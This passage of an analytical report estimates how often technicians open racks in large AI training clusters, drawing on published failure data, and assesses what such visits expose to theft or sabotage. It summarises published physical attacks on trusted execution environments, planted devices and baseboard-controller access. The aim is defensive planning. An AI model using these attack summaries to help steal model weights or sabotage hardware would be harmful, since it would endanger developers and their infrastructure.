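Those numbers cover only the rounds the software might save, but they also imply a minimum for the average number of rounds the real repairs took. The software would have needed at least one round per repair, so if it saved half a round on average, the real repairs must have averaged at least 1.5. The true average for that group was probably higher, since 1.5 would mean that the software got every repair right on the first attempt.

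However, Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a varied sample that was harder than normal, so an ordinary repair may take fewer rounds. Many faults also go away after one reseat. A guess of 1.5 to 2 visits per repair seems reasonable until an operator has its own figures. Repair tickets should supply those figures within a few weeks, although technicians sometimes record the wrong action.

HardwareDx can prescribe several actions in one round, such as reseating two cables and a memory module, and the technician does them all in one visit. But a round could take two visits if the right part isn't in stock. Technicians can save walking time by repairing several servers on one tour of the hall, but each server they open still counts as a visit because someone has to watch each one.

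New hardware probably needs more visits per repair, because diagnostic systems are less accurate on it at first and a wrong diagnosis often leads to another visit. Wen and colleagues tested the diagnostic systems on Nvidia's H200 servers as the hardware became generally available. Google's older rules diagnosed 59.6% of repair cases correctly, and HardwareDx diagnosed 72.2%. The version of HardwareDx from four months later diagnosed 94.2% of the same cases correctly. The extra visits may come when a new cluster's servers are failing most often.

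### What Google's trial implies for visits

Google also compared the two systems in daily use. It randomly assigned half of the H100 machines and 20% of the machines on a new TPU platform to HardwareDx, and the older rules handled the rest. The analysis covered 225 repair windows on H100 machines and 2,567 on TPU machines. Mean repair time fell by 18.3% for the H100 machines and 16.1% for the TPUs.

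The H100 result is much less certain than the TPU result because its sample is small. Its standard error is 7.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 33%, compared with roughly 11% to 21% for TPU machines. In both cases, Google measured its own software using data that it doesn't release.

Wen and colleagues measured repair time, the whole period a machine spends in the loop of testing, diagnosis and repair, including the wait for a technician. They did not measure the number of visits. If all rounds of this loop took about equally long and HardwareDx saved time only by avoiding some of them, visits would fall by the same share as repair time, about one in six.

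Some of the time saved may have come from shorter waits for experts, though. The share of H100 repairs that the software could diagnose without an expert rose from 83% to 94%, and for TPU machines it rose from 73% to 83%. Fewer machines therefore had to wait, which would shorten repairs even if technicians opened the servers just as often. Better diagnosis almost certainly reduces visits, but a planner shouldn't cut the staffing estimate by a sixth on the basis of this trial.

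### Failures that clear without a visit

A hardware fault can crash a training job but leave the hardware usable, so training can resume on the same servers and GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls this a hardware-operable failure.

Some memory errors don't need a technician. HBM's built-in error correction can fix a single flipped bit. If two bits flip in the same small block (32 bytes in recent HBM), the hardware detects the error but can't correct it. The GPU's driver then blocks off the damaged region, and the program that was using it may crash. The rest of the memory still works, so the program can restart on the same GPU. Similarly, if a network link drops out briefly, the training processes can stay stuck after it comes back, and restarting them is enough.

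Published estimates of how often a restart is enough vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% of failures from ByteDance and 73%, on 256 GPUs, from *Unicron*, a 2023 paper by Tao He and colleagues.

The ByteDance figure is easier to interpret because *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes the procedure behind it. The figure comes from 19 training jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. When monitoring points clearly to one machine, such as when a GPU is missing or a disk has failed, the software immediately removes that machine from the job. In less obvious cases it runs tests first, and if they all pass, it restarts the job on the same machines.

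Restarts like these resolved 22.7% of failures, and immediate removals resolved 32.5%. Undoing a recent change to the training code resolved another 9.2%, and a slower search for machines with hidden faults resolved 1.2%. Together these account for about two-thirds of the failures, and the engineers don't break down the rest.

The 22.7% may be too low, because a restart might also have worked for some of the machines that the software removed immediately. The 73% is probably too high for a large cluster. Software errors would raise that figure, and Kim and colleagues don't say how many of the failures were software errors. Also, 256 GPUs is only 32 servers. They also have a reason to stress how common these failures are, since Leto is a system for recovering from them.

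Subtracting either figure from 100% doesn't give the share of failures that need a technician. A job might restart successfully after a link drops out, but a technician may still have to clean or reseat the connector the following week. And a failure that a restart can't fix doesn't always need a technician. Kim and colleagues group GPU resets with repairs and replacements, but staff can usually reset a GPU remotely.

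Operators can also reboot servers remotely. Salpekar and colleagues found that the operating system faults on Meta's servers were mostly temporary, and that rebooting the server cleared them. A wrong setting can also look like failing hardware. ByteDance's engineers once traced a drop in training speed to a diagnostic tool that had accidentally removed a limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, which slowed the GPUs.

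Firmware bugs are harder to classify because staff can often install new firmware over the network, but someone may have to replace a drive that a bug has already locked. Salpekar and colleagues don't say how Meta dealt with its locked drives.

### Sorting Meta's causes

Meta's table of 678 interruptions is the best public basis for estimating what share of failures need a person at the rack. Meta doesn't say which interruptions led to a visit, so the grouping below is a judgement based on what each fault usually requires.

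| Likely response | Causes in Meta's table | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can need hands | HBM, PCIe device, faulty GPU computation, network switch or cable, solid-state drive, GPU on-chip memory, main memory, cooling, GPU thermal parts | 406 | 60% |
| Remote | Software bug, operating system fault, system reboot | 125 | 18% |
| Unclear | Communication timeout, unplanned server maintenance, silent data corruption or invalid numbers, unknown | 147 | 22% |

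The 60% in the first row is lower than the 78% Meta reported for hardware-related interruptions, mainly because Meta must have counted some of the causes in the other two rows as hardware.

The unclear group is hard to reduce, partly because communication timeouts have many possible causes. ByteDance's engineers investigated 26 hung jobs in one month of large training runs and traced 21 to infrastructure and five to users' code. But their infrastructure category includes faults in systems such as remote storage, which a technician at a GPU rack couldn't fix. Salpekar and colleagues also don't explain what the unplanned server maintenance was. If every unclear interruption led to a visit, the hands-on share would be 82%.

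That is very unlikely, and even 60% is probably too high. HBM errors caused the most interruptions, and some of them leave the GPU usable. The firmware bug caused some of the PCIe and solid-state drive interruptions. If, for example, half of the HBM interruptions needed no visit, and half of the PCIe and drive interruptions needed only new firmware, the share would fall to 37%. Both fractions are guesses, but the estimate depends heavily on details that Meta hasn't published.

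Repeat failures also raise the figure, because a server that stops the job several times may need only one repair. Seven servers caused Meta's 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers, so they would have needed at most seven repairs if each repair worked the first time. GPUs that failed only occasionally probably caused repeat interruptions too, though Meta gives no server counts for the other causes.

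For planning, it seems fair to assume that between about one-third and 60% of failures need hands-on repair. A security planner should start from 60%, because having too few people to watch repairs is worse than having a few too many. At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, that is about 1.4 hands-on repairs per 1,000 servers per day.

ByteDance's data provide a rough check on the estimate from Meta's table. Its engineers list how they resolved every incident in two training jobs on 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 servers. They resolved 143 incidents by removing one or more servers and restarting in the first job, which ran for three months, and 80 in the second, which ran for one month. Those are about 1.3 and 2.2 such incidents per 1,000 servers per day, in the same general range as the estimate.

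Not every removed server needs repair, however. When a job hangs, ByteDance's software removes a whole group of servers that work together instead of waiting to find the faulty ones. In a job of that size, the group can be eight servers, of which usually only one or two are faulty. In one case the software removed six servers, and several days of background testing showed that two had defective GPU cores. The other four presumably needed no repair. The removal counts may also include some plain restarts, since the list has no separate entry for them.

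### Visits that interruption counts leave out

Every visit described so far began with an interruption to a training job. Technicians also open racks for many other reasons, some of which could be more common than repairs.

Dust on the end of a fibre can make a network link drop out now and then, and a technician can often fix it by cleaning the connector or reseating the transceiver. ByteDance's software ignores a single network alert and acts only after several, such as two within five minutes, because many links recover by themselves. A link that keeps dropping out will still need attention at some point, even if the job never stops. Google's repair figures don't include these faults, because HardwareDx examines one machine at a time and doesn't cover the network between machines.

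A count of training interruptions leaves out failures in servers that aren't running a large training job, such as a spare that fails its self-check, a server waiting for work, or a server that answers users' requests. These servers still need repair, so a planner should apply the failure rate to every powered server on the site, not only to those in the main training job. Parts with a backup, such as power supplies, need a separate estimate.

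Installation may be the largest omission while a site is growing. After installation, a new machine at Google goes through the same cycle of tests, diagnosis and repair before it does any work. Contracts require a certain percentage of the machines in a new cluster to be working before Google hands it over, so technicians must handle the difficult cases quickly. In Wen and colleagues' trial, HardwareDx shortened the repair time that determines the handover date by 28.3% for H100 machines and 25.1% for TPU machines.

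If a company installed the reference cluster's 50,000 servers in one year, it would average about 137 a day. That is more than the 115 interruptions a day expected in the finished cluster at Meta's lower rate, and every installation needs a person on site. Much of this work would happen in halls that don't hold model weights yet, where access rules can be looser. But if the company starts training in the first halls while it is still filling the last ones, installers and model weights will be on the same site for months.

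Planned maintenance is missing too, because Meta's rates include only unexpected interruptions. Some of it, such as firmware upgrades, needs nobody at the rack, but a technician has to be there to replace a part that proves unreliable. Changing one cable in every server within a year would add 137 visits a day to the reference cluster. This work has to be done, but it is easier to staff than repairs because engineers can schedule it.

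Finally, contractors service the cooling, batteries and power equipment. Meta's table lists only two interruptions from cooling, but pumps and filters need regular service even when nothing has failed. Much of this equipment is in separate plant rooms, and work there doesn't count as a visit to a rack. Liquid cooling pipes, however, run into the racks, so a leak or a worn seal could bring an outside engineer to an open server. Operators don't seem to publish how often this happens. Maintenance contracts are a better source, because they usually state how many service visits the supplier will make each year.

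## Estimating visits per hour for a cluster of a given size

To estimate how often people work on the racks, a planner multiplies four numbers, then adds the visits that have nothing to do with a stopped training job:

visits per day = (servers × interruptions per server per day × hands-on share × visits per repair) + visits without an interruption

The first two numbers give interruptions per day. Applying the hands-on share gives repairs per day, applying the last factor gives visits per day, and dividing by 24 gives the average number of visits per hour. Writing down the result of each step lets an operator check interruptions against job logs, repairs against the ticket system, and visits against the rough count in the hall's access log.

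### Three cases for the reference cluster

The table below works through the formula for 50,000 servers. It leaves out visits without an interruption, which come in later.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.4 | Meta's 32,000-GPU job; for the high case, its figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs |
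| Interruptions per day | 115 | 115 | 320 | Arithmetic |
| Hands-on share | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Judgement, from sorting Meta's causes |
| Repairs per day | 35 | 69 | 256 | Arithmetic |
| Visits per repair | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Assumption, guided by Google's repair process |
| Visits per day | 35 | 104 | 512 | Arithmetic |
| Visits per hour | 1.4 | 4.3 | 21 | Arithmetic |

Only the 2.3 is a clear measurement. The high case is about 15 times the low one, mostly because it sets three inputs near their upper limits at once. That combination is unlikely, so the high case is best for stress-testing a staffing plan and the central case for setting a budget.

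The low case is also optimistic, because it assumes that technicians fix every fault on the first visit, which is hard to believe given Google's repair records. It uses the same interruption rate as the central case because no lower rate is well supported for a job of this size.

### Smaller and larger clusters

The estimated number of visits is proportional to the number of servers, so the figures in the table can be scaled to other cluster sizes. The table gives visits per day, with visits per hour in brackets.

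| GPUs | Servers | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 9 (0.4) | 26 (1.1) | 128 (5.3) |
| 400,000 | 50,000 | 35 (1.4) | 104 (4.3) | 512 (21) |
| 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 86 (3.6) | 259 (11) | 1,280 (53) |

By the same arithmetic, a site reaches one visit an hour at about 93,000 GPUs in the central case, 280,000 in the low case and 19,000 in the high case.

Proportional scaling may underestimate visits at large sites. If size itself explains why Salpekar and colleagues give a much higher rate per server at 100,000 GPUs than at 32,000, the high column is more accurate for the largest clusters. Wen and colleagues cite slightly more frequent failures at 100,000 GPUs, one every 15 to 18 minutes. At one failure every 15 minutes, the reference cluster's high case would rise to about 610 visits a day, or 26 an hour.

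### Checking the central case another way

IBM's failure data come from a different fleet and were counted differently. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development*, about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed in an average month over two years, and 5% in the worst month. At those rates, 33 to 83 servers would crash per day in a fleet of 50,000. The central case of 69 repairs a day is within that range but about twice IBM's average.

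IBM's count is probably too low for this purpose because it covers only crashes of the whole server. IBM also lists hardware faults that leave the server running, such as a failed GPU, corrupted HBM or a dead network port, but gives no rate for them. If one such fault needed repair for every crash, IBM's average would be 67 a day, almost the same as the central case.

Adjusting for the age of the hardware, however, lowers the estimate. Vela used A100 GPUs, and *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through failures, cites a finding that H100s last twice as long between failures. Halving IBM's rates gives 17 to 42 crashes a day. The comparison therefore supports an estimate of tens of repairs a day, but it isn't precise enough to show whether 35 or 69 is more accurate.

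Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, models the upkeep of a data centre in space and estimates 70.2 unplanned interventions a year per megawatt of computing. The reference cluster would draw 600 megawatts at 1,500 watts per GPU, an assumption from the industry slide that Borrill reproduces. At Turyshev's rate, it would need about 115 interventions a day, close to the 104 visits a day in the central case.

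This agreement is mostly luck, because the space model includes spacecraft parts that no ground site has, uses robots for the work, and relies on assumed failure rates. Its more useful result is that planned replacement of ageing equipment takes 323 to 349 operations per megawatt-year, nearly five times the unplanned work. A ground operator would probably replace whole servers instead of small modules, which takes far fewer operations. Replacing 50,000 servers every five years would take about 27 visits a day.

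Epoch AI estimates 20 server failures an hour for a million GPUs, which would be eight an hour for the reference cluster. With the central values for hands-on share and visits per repair, that gives about seven visits an hour. Epoch AI's estimate is based on Meta's Llama 3 run, so it shows the effect of using that run's failure rate but is not an independent check.

### Cables and transceivers

Network repairs need to be counted separately because many broken links never interrupt a job. At the Alibaba rate that Borrill cites, links between network cards and their first switches would fail about 7.6 times a day in the reference cluster.

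The central case already includes most of these faults. Network switches and cables caused 36 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's table, or about 6 of the 115 a day, so adding Alibaba's 7.6 to the total would count many of the same faults twice. *SHIFT* reports that Alibaba attributes 6.7% of its training failures to optical parts, and applying that share to the 115 gives a similar number, 7.7 a day.

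The estimate should also include links between switches, where a failure often stops nothing but still leads to a low-priority repair, as in the network that Araujo and colleagues describe. At the industry slide's figure of about five transceivers per GPU, or two and a half links, the reference cluster would have a million links, 600,000 of them between switches. At Alibaba's rate, about 11 of those 600,000 would fail each day. Repairing a link can require work at both ends, so these failures add 11 to 23 visits a day and bring the central case to between 115 and 126.

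Alibaba measured only the links nearest the servers, and some of those may be copper, which fails less often than fibre, so the failure rate for links between switches could be higher. It is very unlikely to be as high as the illustrative rate in *MCCL*. Applied to the server links alone, that rate would add about twice as many visits as everything else in the central case.

Flaps are harder to count. The slide's assumptions give 160 a day in the reference cluster. If one in ten, which is a guess, ended with a technician cleaning or reseating a connector, that would add 16 visits a day. Araujo and colleagues describe leaving flapping links between switches in service because the network cards detect bad paths and route traffic around them. An operator with a similar network could put off most of this work.

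### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Visits per day | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 2.3 to 6.4 | 104 to 288 | 2.8 |
| Hands-on share | 0.3 to 0.8 | 52 to 138 | 2.7 |
| Visits per repair | 1 to 2 | 69 to 138 | 2.0 |
| Visits without an interruption, per day | 0 to 137 | 104 to 241 | 2.3 |

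The estimate is most sensitive to the interruption rate and nearly as sensitive to the hands-on share. The 137 in the last row is the number of servers a company would install per day if it filled the whole site in a year.

An operator can measure the interruption rate quickly. At 115 interruptions a day, ten days of job logs would contain about 1,150, enough to estimate the average to within a few percent if they arrive at random. Measuring the share that require hands-on work takes longer, because someone has to match each interruption to a repair ticket. That share is probably the input most worth investigating before a site opens.

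IBM's most common problem was a PCIe connection that dropped to a slower speed, and resetting the device, often by rebooting a virtual machine, fixed it at least 95% of the time. PCIe faults caused 122 of Meta's 678 interruptions. If 95% of those could also be fixed remotely, the share of interruptions needing hands-on work would fall from 60% to 43%, and the central case from 104 visits a day to 74. Meta's PCIe faults were more serious than IBM's, though, and included failing drives and GPUs with uncorrectable errors, so the real reduction would be smaller.

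Some published failure rates are well above the high case. *TrainMover* attributes to Meta a rate of one failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs, which would mean about 1,200 interruptions a day in the reference cluster. With the central share and visits per repair, that is 45 visits an hour. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* cites an Alibaba cluster where 1.5% of servers failed each day, which gives 28 visits an hour by the same method.

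Neither figure is a good basis for planning. Meta's later and much larger jobs failed at a fraction of that 7.9-hour rate, and the survey doesn't say what counted as a failure at Alibaba. But the same survey describes a cluster called Acme that had a failure every one to two days on about 1,000 GPUs. That is 4 to 8 failures per 1,000 servers per day, a range that includes the high case's 6.4. A planner should therefore treat the high rate as a real possibility.

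### Busy hours

An average of 4.3 visits an hour doesn't mean four visits every hour. If faults arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the number in any given hour follows the Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k visits is

P(k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where λ is the average, here 4.3. Adding up the chances of zero to nine visits and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of ten or more, which is about 1.3%. That is around 115 hours a year, or one hour in every three days. An hour with no visits at all is about equally likely.

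This assumes technicians go to each fault as it appears, day and night. If the site did all its repairs in a 12-hour day shift, it would average 8.6 visits per hour during that shift, and the chance of ten or more in an hour would rise to 36%. A site with plenty of spare servers can spread the work out.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) provides some evidence for the Poisson assumption. It examined years of network incidents at Facebook and found that times to failure closely followed an exponential curve, the pattern that Poisson arrivals produce. Epoch AI uses the same assumption for GPU failures. But Facebook's data predate today's training clusters, and nobody seems to have published a test of the assumption on a large GPU fleet.

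Real faults probably bunch together more than this, because many have a shared cause. Araujo and colleagues describe one switch transceiver that glitched and dropped four links within moments, each going to a different server. Meta's drive firmware bug affected a whole model of drive. The Facebook study found that link failure rates differed between suppliers by factors of ten or more, so a single delivery of unreliable parts could keep technicians busy in one hall for weeks.

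Repairs can also cause faults. According to Araujo and colleagues, a technician fixing one link inevitably disturbs neighbouring links and makes them flap. A visit to a crowded rack may therefore well lead to another visit.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that visits are bunched so that one hour in ten has three times as many as the others, while the overall average stays at 4.3 per hour. The quiet hours then average 3.6 visits and the busy ones 10.8. The chance of ten or more visits in a randomly chosen hour rises from 1.3% to nearly 7%, or about 12 hours a week. A staffing plan based only on the average would not account for this increase.

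### New servers

The central rate comes from a settled cluster, and new servers fail much more often. Suppose 5,000 servers, a tenth of the reference cluster, are in their first months and fail at 20 per 1,000 servers a day. That is the early rate vivo AI Lab reported, if its percentages refer to servers. Those 5,000 servers would have 100 failures a day, about as many as the other 45,000 combined. Visits would rise from 104 to about 183 a day, or 7.6 an hour.

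New machines may also need more visits per repair. Wen and colleagues report that after six months of work on a new platform, Google's engineers had seen only half as many kinds of failure as on older ones. If repairs on the new servers took two visits each instead of 1.5, the total would reach about 213 visits a day. The new servers, a tenth of the cluster, would account for more than half of them.

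### Rack-scale machines

If Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, such as the GB200 systems, had as many faults per GPU as eight-GPU servers, the reference cluster would still need 104 visits a day. It would have about 5,600 of these racks, so a technician would open each one every 54 days on average. With two eight-GPU servers to a rack, as in Meta's earlier cluster, there would be 25,000 racks, and each would go about 240 days between visits.

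Repairs could also become more urgent. *Rail-only* (2023), a paper on network design, points out that the GPUs in one of these racks exchange data over very fast private links. If one fails and the job borrows a replacement from another rack, traffic to the replacement has to use the slower general network, which slows the whole group. To avoid this, the operator has to keep spare GPUs inside each rack, take the whole rack out of the job, or send a technician quickly. Urgent repairs leave less room to move visits out of busy hours.

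### Does "hourly" hold for the largest sites?

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest sites in operation as of November 2026, with their size in megawatts of computing equipment. The table converts megawatts to GPUs, again at 1,500 watts per GPU. The last row is the average of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in July 2026, whose combined capacity was 15.7 gigawatts.

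| Site | Computing power (MW) | GPUs at 1,500 W each | Visits per hour: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 691,000 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 37 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 631,000 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 34 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 549,000 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 29 |
| Average tracked site | 159 | 106,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 5.6 |

At the three largest sites, technicians would work on a rack at least twice an hour in the low case and six or seven times an hour in the central case. The average across all sites is close to one visit an hour, but a few very large sites raise that average, so most sites probably have less than one. A 50-megawatt site would have about nine visits a day.

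The chip counts are rough. It's unclear whether the slide's figure of 1,500 watts per GPU includes cooling, which adds 20 to 50% to a site's power use according to Epoch AI. If it does, each GPU uses less than 1,500 watts before cooling, and the sites hold more GPUs than the table shows. The New Carlisle estimate is the least certain because Amazon also designs its own accelerators, which may draw much less power than Nvidia's.

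Using "H100 equivalents" in place of a chip count overestimates visits for clusters of newer chips. The unit measures computing performance relative to the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2 in 2026, which would give 15 visits an hour in the formula, more than double the estimate from power. Each newer chip does more work, but a technician still replaces chips one at a time. For the same reason, visits should grow more slowly than the computing capacity of the largest site, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

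These totals are for a whole site. Araujo and colleagues describe training jobs on 50,000 to 75,000 GPUs, and the servers in a job of that size would need 13 to 19 visits a day in the central case. A building with 24,000 GPUs, like those in Meta's earlier cluster, would need about six a day, or one every four hours. The reference cluster would fill about 17 such buildings.

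## Judging what a visit exposes

A visit count gives equal weight to a technician who changes a fan and one who carries a drive out of the building, though the two visits expose very different things. To decide which visits need the most protection, a planner has to know what each visitor can reach and what state the machine is in at the time.

### What is within reach at an open rack

Most of the weights near a technician are in HBM, with some copies in main memory. Both lose their contents when the power goes off. Google tests a faulty server for hours before a technician arrives, so by then its memory probably holds only test data. The servers around it are usually still training. In a rack of two servers, someone repairing one is within arm's reach of the other, which by the earlier estimate holds 3 to 6.5 gigabytes of a 4-terabyte model.

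Drives keep their contents without power. The storage racks matter most because they hold complete checkpoints. A drive in a training server might hold cached pieces of a checkpoint, training code, logs or passwords, depending on how the operator configures the software. If every drive interruption in the central case led to a replacement, technicians would remove about five drives a day from the reference cluster, or 1,900 a year. The firmware bug inflates Meta's count, but most drive failures never stop a job, so the real number could well be higher.

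Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets staff control the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that a technician who logs in to it gets full access to the server, much like plugging in a keyboard and monitor. They call this route "extremely powerful" and warn that misuse could be catastrophic. The controllers have their own network connections, so a weakness at one rack could affect many other servers.

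The cables between servers carry model weights whenever a recovering replica fetches its state from a healthy one or the job saves a checkpoint. Unless the software encrypts the weights before sending them, the network is then as sensitive as the storage.

A removed GPU holds no model weights once it has lost power, but it keeps its cryptographic identity. Nvidia burns a unique private key into each H100 at the factory (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). An operator should therefore remove a retired GPU from the list of trusted devices.

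### Theft, sabotage and planted devices

Stealing a model through ordinary repairs to training servers would be close to hopeless, because each server holds only a small part of the model and, in the central case, a technician visits it only about once every 480 days. The weights also change at every training step, so pieces taken in different weeks would come from different versions of the model.

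Servers that answer users' requests are more exposed than training servers, because each holds far more of the model and a finished model no longer changes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has about 1.4 terabytes of HBM, so three could hold all 4 terabytes of the model. Each would have a third of the weights, a few hundred times as much as a training server. A 72-GPU rack used for training falls in between, with roughly 1% of the weights at the replica sizes Meta uses.

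The small share per server also doesn't protect the developer's methods. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that an algorithmic secret can be just a couple of lines of code. Every training server has to run the training code, so a single server might expose all of it.

Encryption doesn't prevent sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to read any data. Crude damage would achieve little, since the operator already expects more than a hundred interruptions a day and has spare servers ready. Damage that quietly corrupts results is more worrying. Meta's engineers needed hours or days to trace accidental cases of silent data corruption, and a deliberate case would presumably look much the same. Thiergart expects the incentive for covert sabotage to grow steeply once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, since even a gradual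 loss of performance could then put a developer far behind.

A device planted during a visit keeps working after the visitor leaves, and it could be used for theft or sabotage. One device might give a remote attacker a way into the network that connects the servers, which weakens the argument that nobody could visit enough servers to collect a whole model. A short visit to a spare server with no weights on it can therefore matter as much as a visit to a busy one.

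Thiergart and her co-authors allow for these differences in their draft SL5 standard, where the construction rules for a site depend on whether its operator wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithms. An assessor should find out which threats the operator wants to stop before looking at any access rule, since a site can be well protected against one and badly exposed to another.

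### How confidential computing works

Operators can encrypt data on drives and networks, but a processor normally has to work on it unencrypted. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data during that stage by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's main memory with keys that the server's operating system never has, so even an administrator can't read what is inside. Intel's version for server processors is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protected area to its GPUs.

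The other half of confidential computing is attestation, a way for a machine to prove what it is and which code it is running:

1. The customer's software sends the GPU a request containing a fresh random number.
2. The GPU reports measurements of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the identity key from the factory.
3. The software, or a checking service that Nvidia runs, compares the signature with Nvidia's certificates and the measurements with the expected values. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
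4. If everything matches, the software starts sending data. If the firmware is wrong or the chip isn't genuine, it refuses.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, as protected in the processor's memory, on the PCIe link, in GPU memory and on the NVLink connections between GPUs. The previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. In confidential mode, both generations also block the management controller from reaching customers' data and disable a debugging port.

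Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, introduced HBM encryption, but it did not test this because no cloud provider yet offered the chip in confidential mode. *CloakLM* (2026) says that the weights sit unencrypted in HBM on both generations, and that the hardware only controls which programs may read them. It explains that the GPU reads the weights constantly, so encrypting every read would slow it too much. The newer account is probably right, and it is also safer to plan around.

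This matters less for an ordinary repair visit. HBM is inside the same sealed package as the processor, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of Nvidia's system, classes opening the package to probe it as a sophisticated attack. An attacker would need a laboratory to do that, so a stolen or borrowed GPU board is a greater concern than a technician at the rack. Even then, the board would lose its weights as soon as someone cut the power.

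### Why confidential computing doesn't settle the matter

Thiergart and colleagues write in the draft standard that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. This is accurate for the processor makers, but Nvidia's threat model covers "basic physical attacks" and excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

In 2025, researchers used two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from memory covered by the processor makers' protections. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail researchers took keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines with equipment costing under $1,000, and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection.

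AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the attack worked and says that AMD plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise says that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope.

This leaves a gap between the vendors' promises. One of Nvidia's stated goals is to stop devices inserted into PCIe or main-memory connections from leaking data or code. But the processor protects main memory, and Intel and AMD don't promise to stop such devices there. A buyer who reads only Nvidia's document could easily believe the risk is covered. The gap will last for years because a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

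*TEE Anchor* also notes that an attacker has to install something on the machine, so servers in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. Guards offer less protection against repair staff than against outsiders, because repair staff are already past the guards and have a good reason to open the server. Nvidia's own paper mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as part of securing a system, so confidential computing can't replace the access rules.

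Confidential computing also does little against sabotage. Nvidia does not claim to protect against attacks that only stop the machine from working, such as cutting power to a GPU. It is unclear how well the technology suits large training jobs. Nvidia's Blackwell mode covers up to eight GPUs in one protected virtual machine, so a job on thousands of servers would need separate protection for the traffic between them. No developer seems to have described a large training run that used confidential computing.

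The draft SL5 standard would require much more than Blackwell provides. Accelerators would control their own memory isolation, whereas Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE. They would also detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and might erase that data in response. The draft lists as an open question whether such accelerators will be available in time.

### Does being near a server give access to its data?

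Some cloud engineers argue that a technician's visit doesn't expose customers' data. In a well-designed cloud, they say, staff have no account that can read that data, and special chips check the firmware when a server starts, so a person in the data hall has no more access than anyone else. Amazon makes this claim about its Nitro servers, even for maintenance staff. Anthropic, in a paper on running models confidentially, includes restricted operator access among the guarantees that a service provider should give.

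Others reply that these claims cover only logins and software, and that a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could read the weights while a server is using them. The 2025 attacks and the vendors' own exclusions support this view.

Both sides can be right, because a technician with site access and basic tools poses a different threat from a team of specialists left alone with a server. Three conditions determine which of these a particular visit more closely resembles.

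**Time at the rack.** Even a short visit can leave time for an attack, though unlimited access is rare during a repair, particularly when a second person is watching. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a report that the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, less than almost any repair. According to the same report, the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. A technician without a login would need an accomplice or a separate software break-in, so an operator can gain a lot by ensuring that nobody has both rack access and administrator rights. A repair that takes two or three visits also allows more total time with the server than any single log entry shows.

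**Encryption.** An encrypted drive is of little use to a thief who doesn't also have the key. If the server stores the key on its motherboard, taking the drive alone doesn't expose the data, but taking the whole server may. Whether memory and links are encrypted depends on the GPU generation and on whether the operator has turned on confidential mode. An assessor should ask for the current settings, because the operator may not be using the encryption the hardware supports.

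What a visit exposes depends partly on whether the server is running. A server that has lost power has no weights in memory, but its drives keep their data. A running server has weights in memory but can enforce its protections. When a reset switches confidential mode on or off, Nvidia's H100 GPU blocks access to its memory until the firmware has wiped it, and any reset destroys the keys for the protected session. An operator could require a reset and a power-off before anyone opens a server.

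The next table applies these conditions to common kinds of visit. The entries are judgements based on how servers normally work, so an operator's own design may change them.

| Visit | Usual state of the equipment | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a GPU board or memory module | Server out of the job and switched off, neighbours training | A planted device in the open server |
| Replacing a drive | Server running or switched off | Data on the drive that leaves |
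| Swapping a power supply or fan | Often still running | Management and USB ports, nearby cables |
| Cleaning or reseating a fibre | Server and switch running | Traffic on the link, disturbance of other links |
| Servicing a network switch | Running or switched off | Traffic from many servers, stored settings |
| Installing a new server | No weights on it yet | A planted device or altered part |

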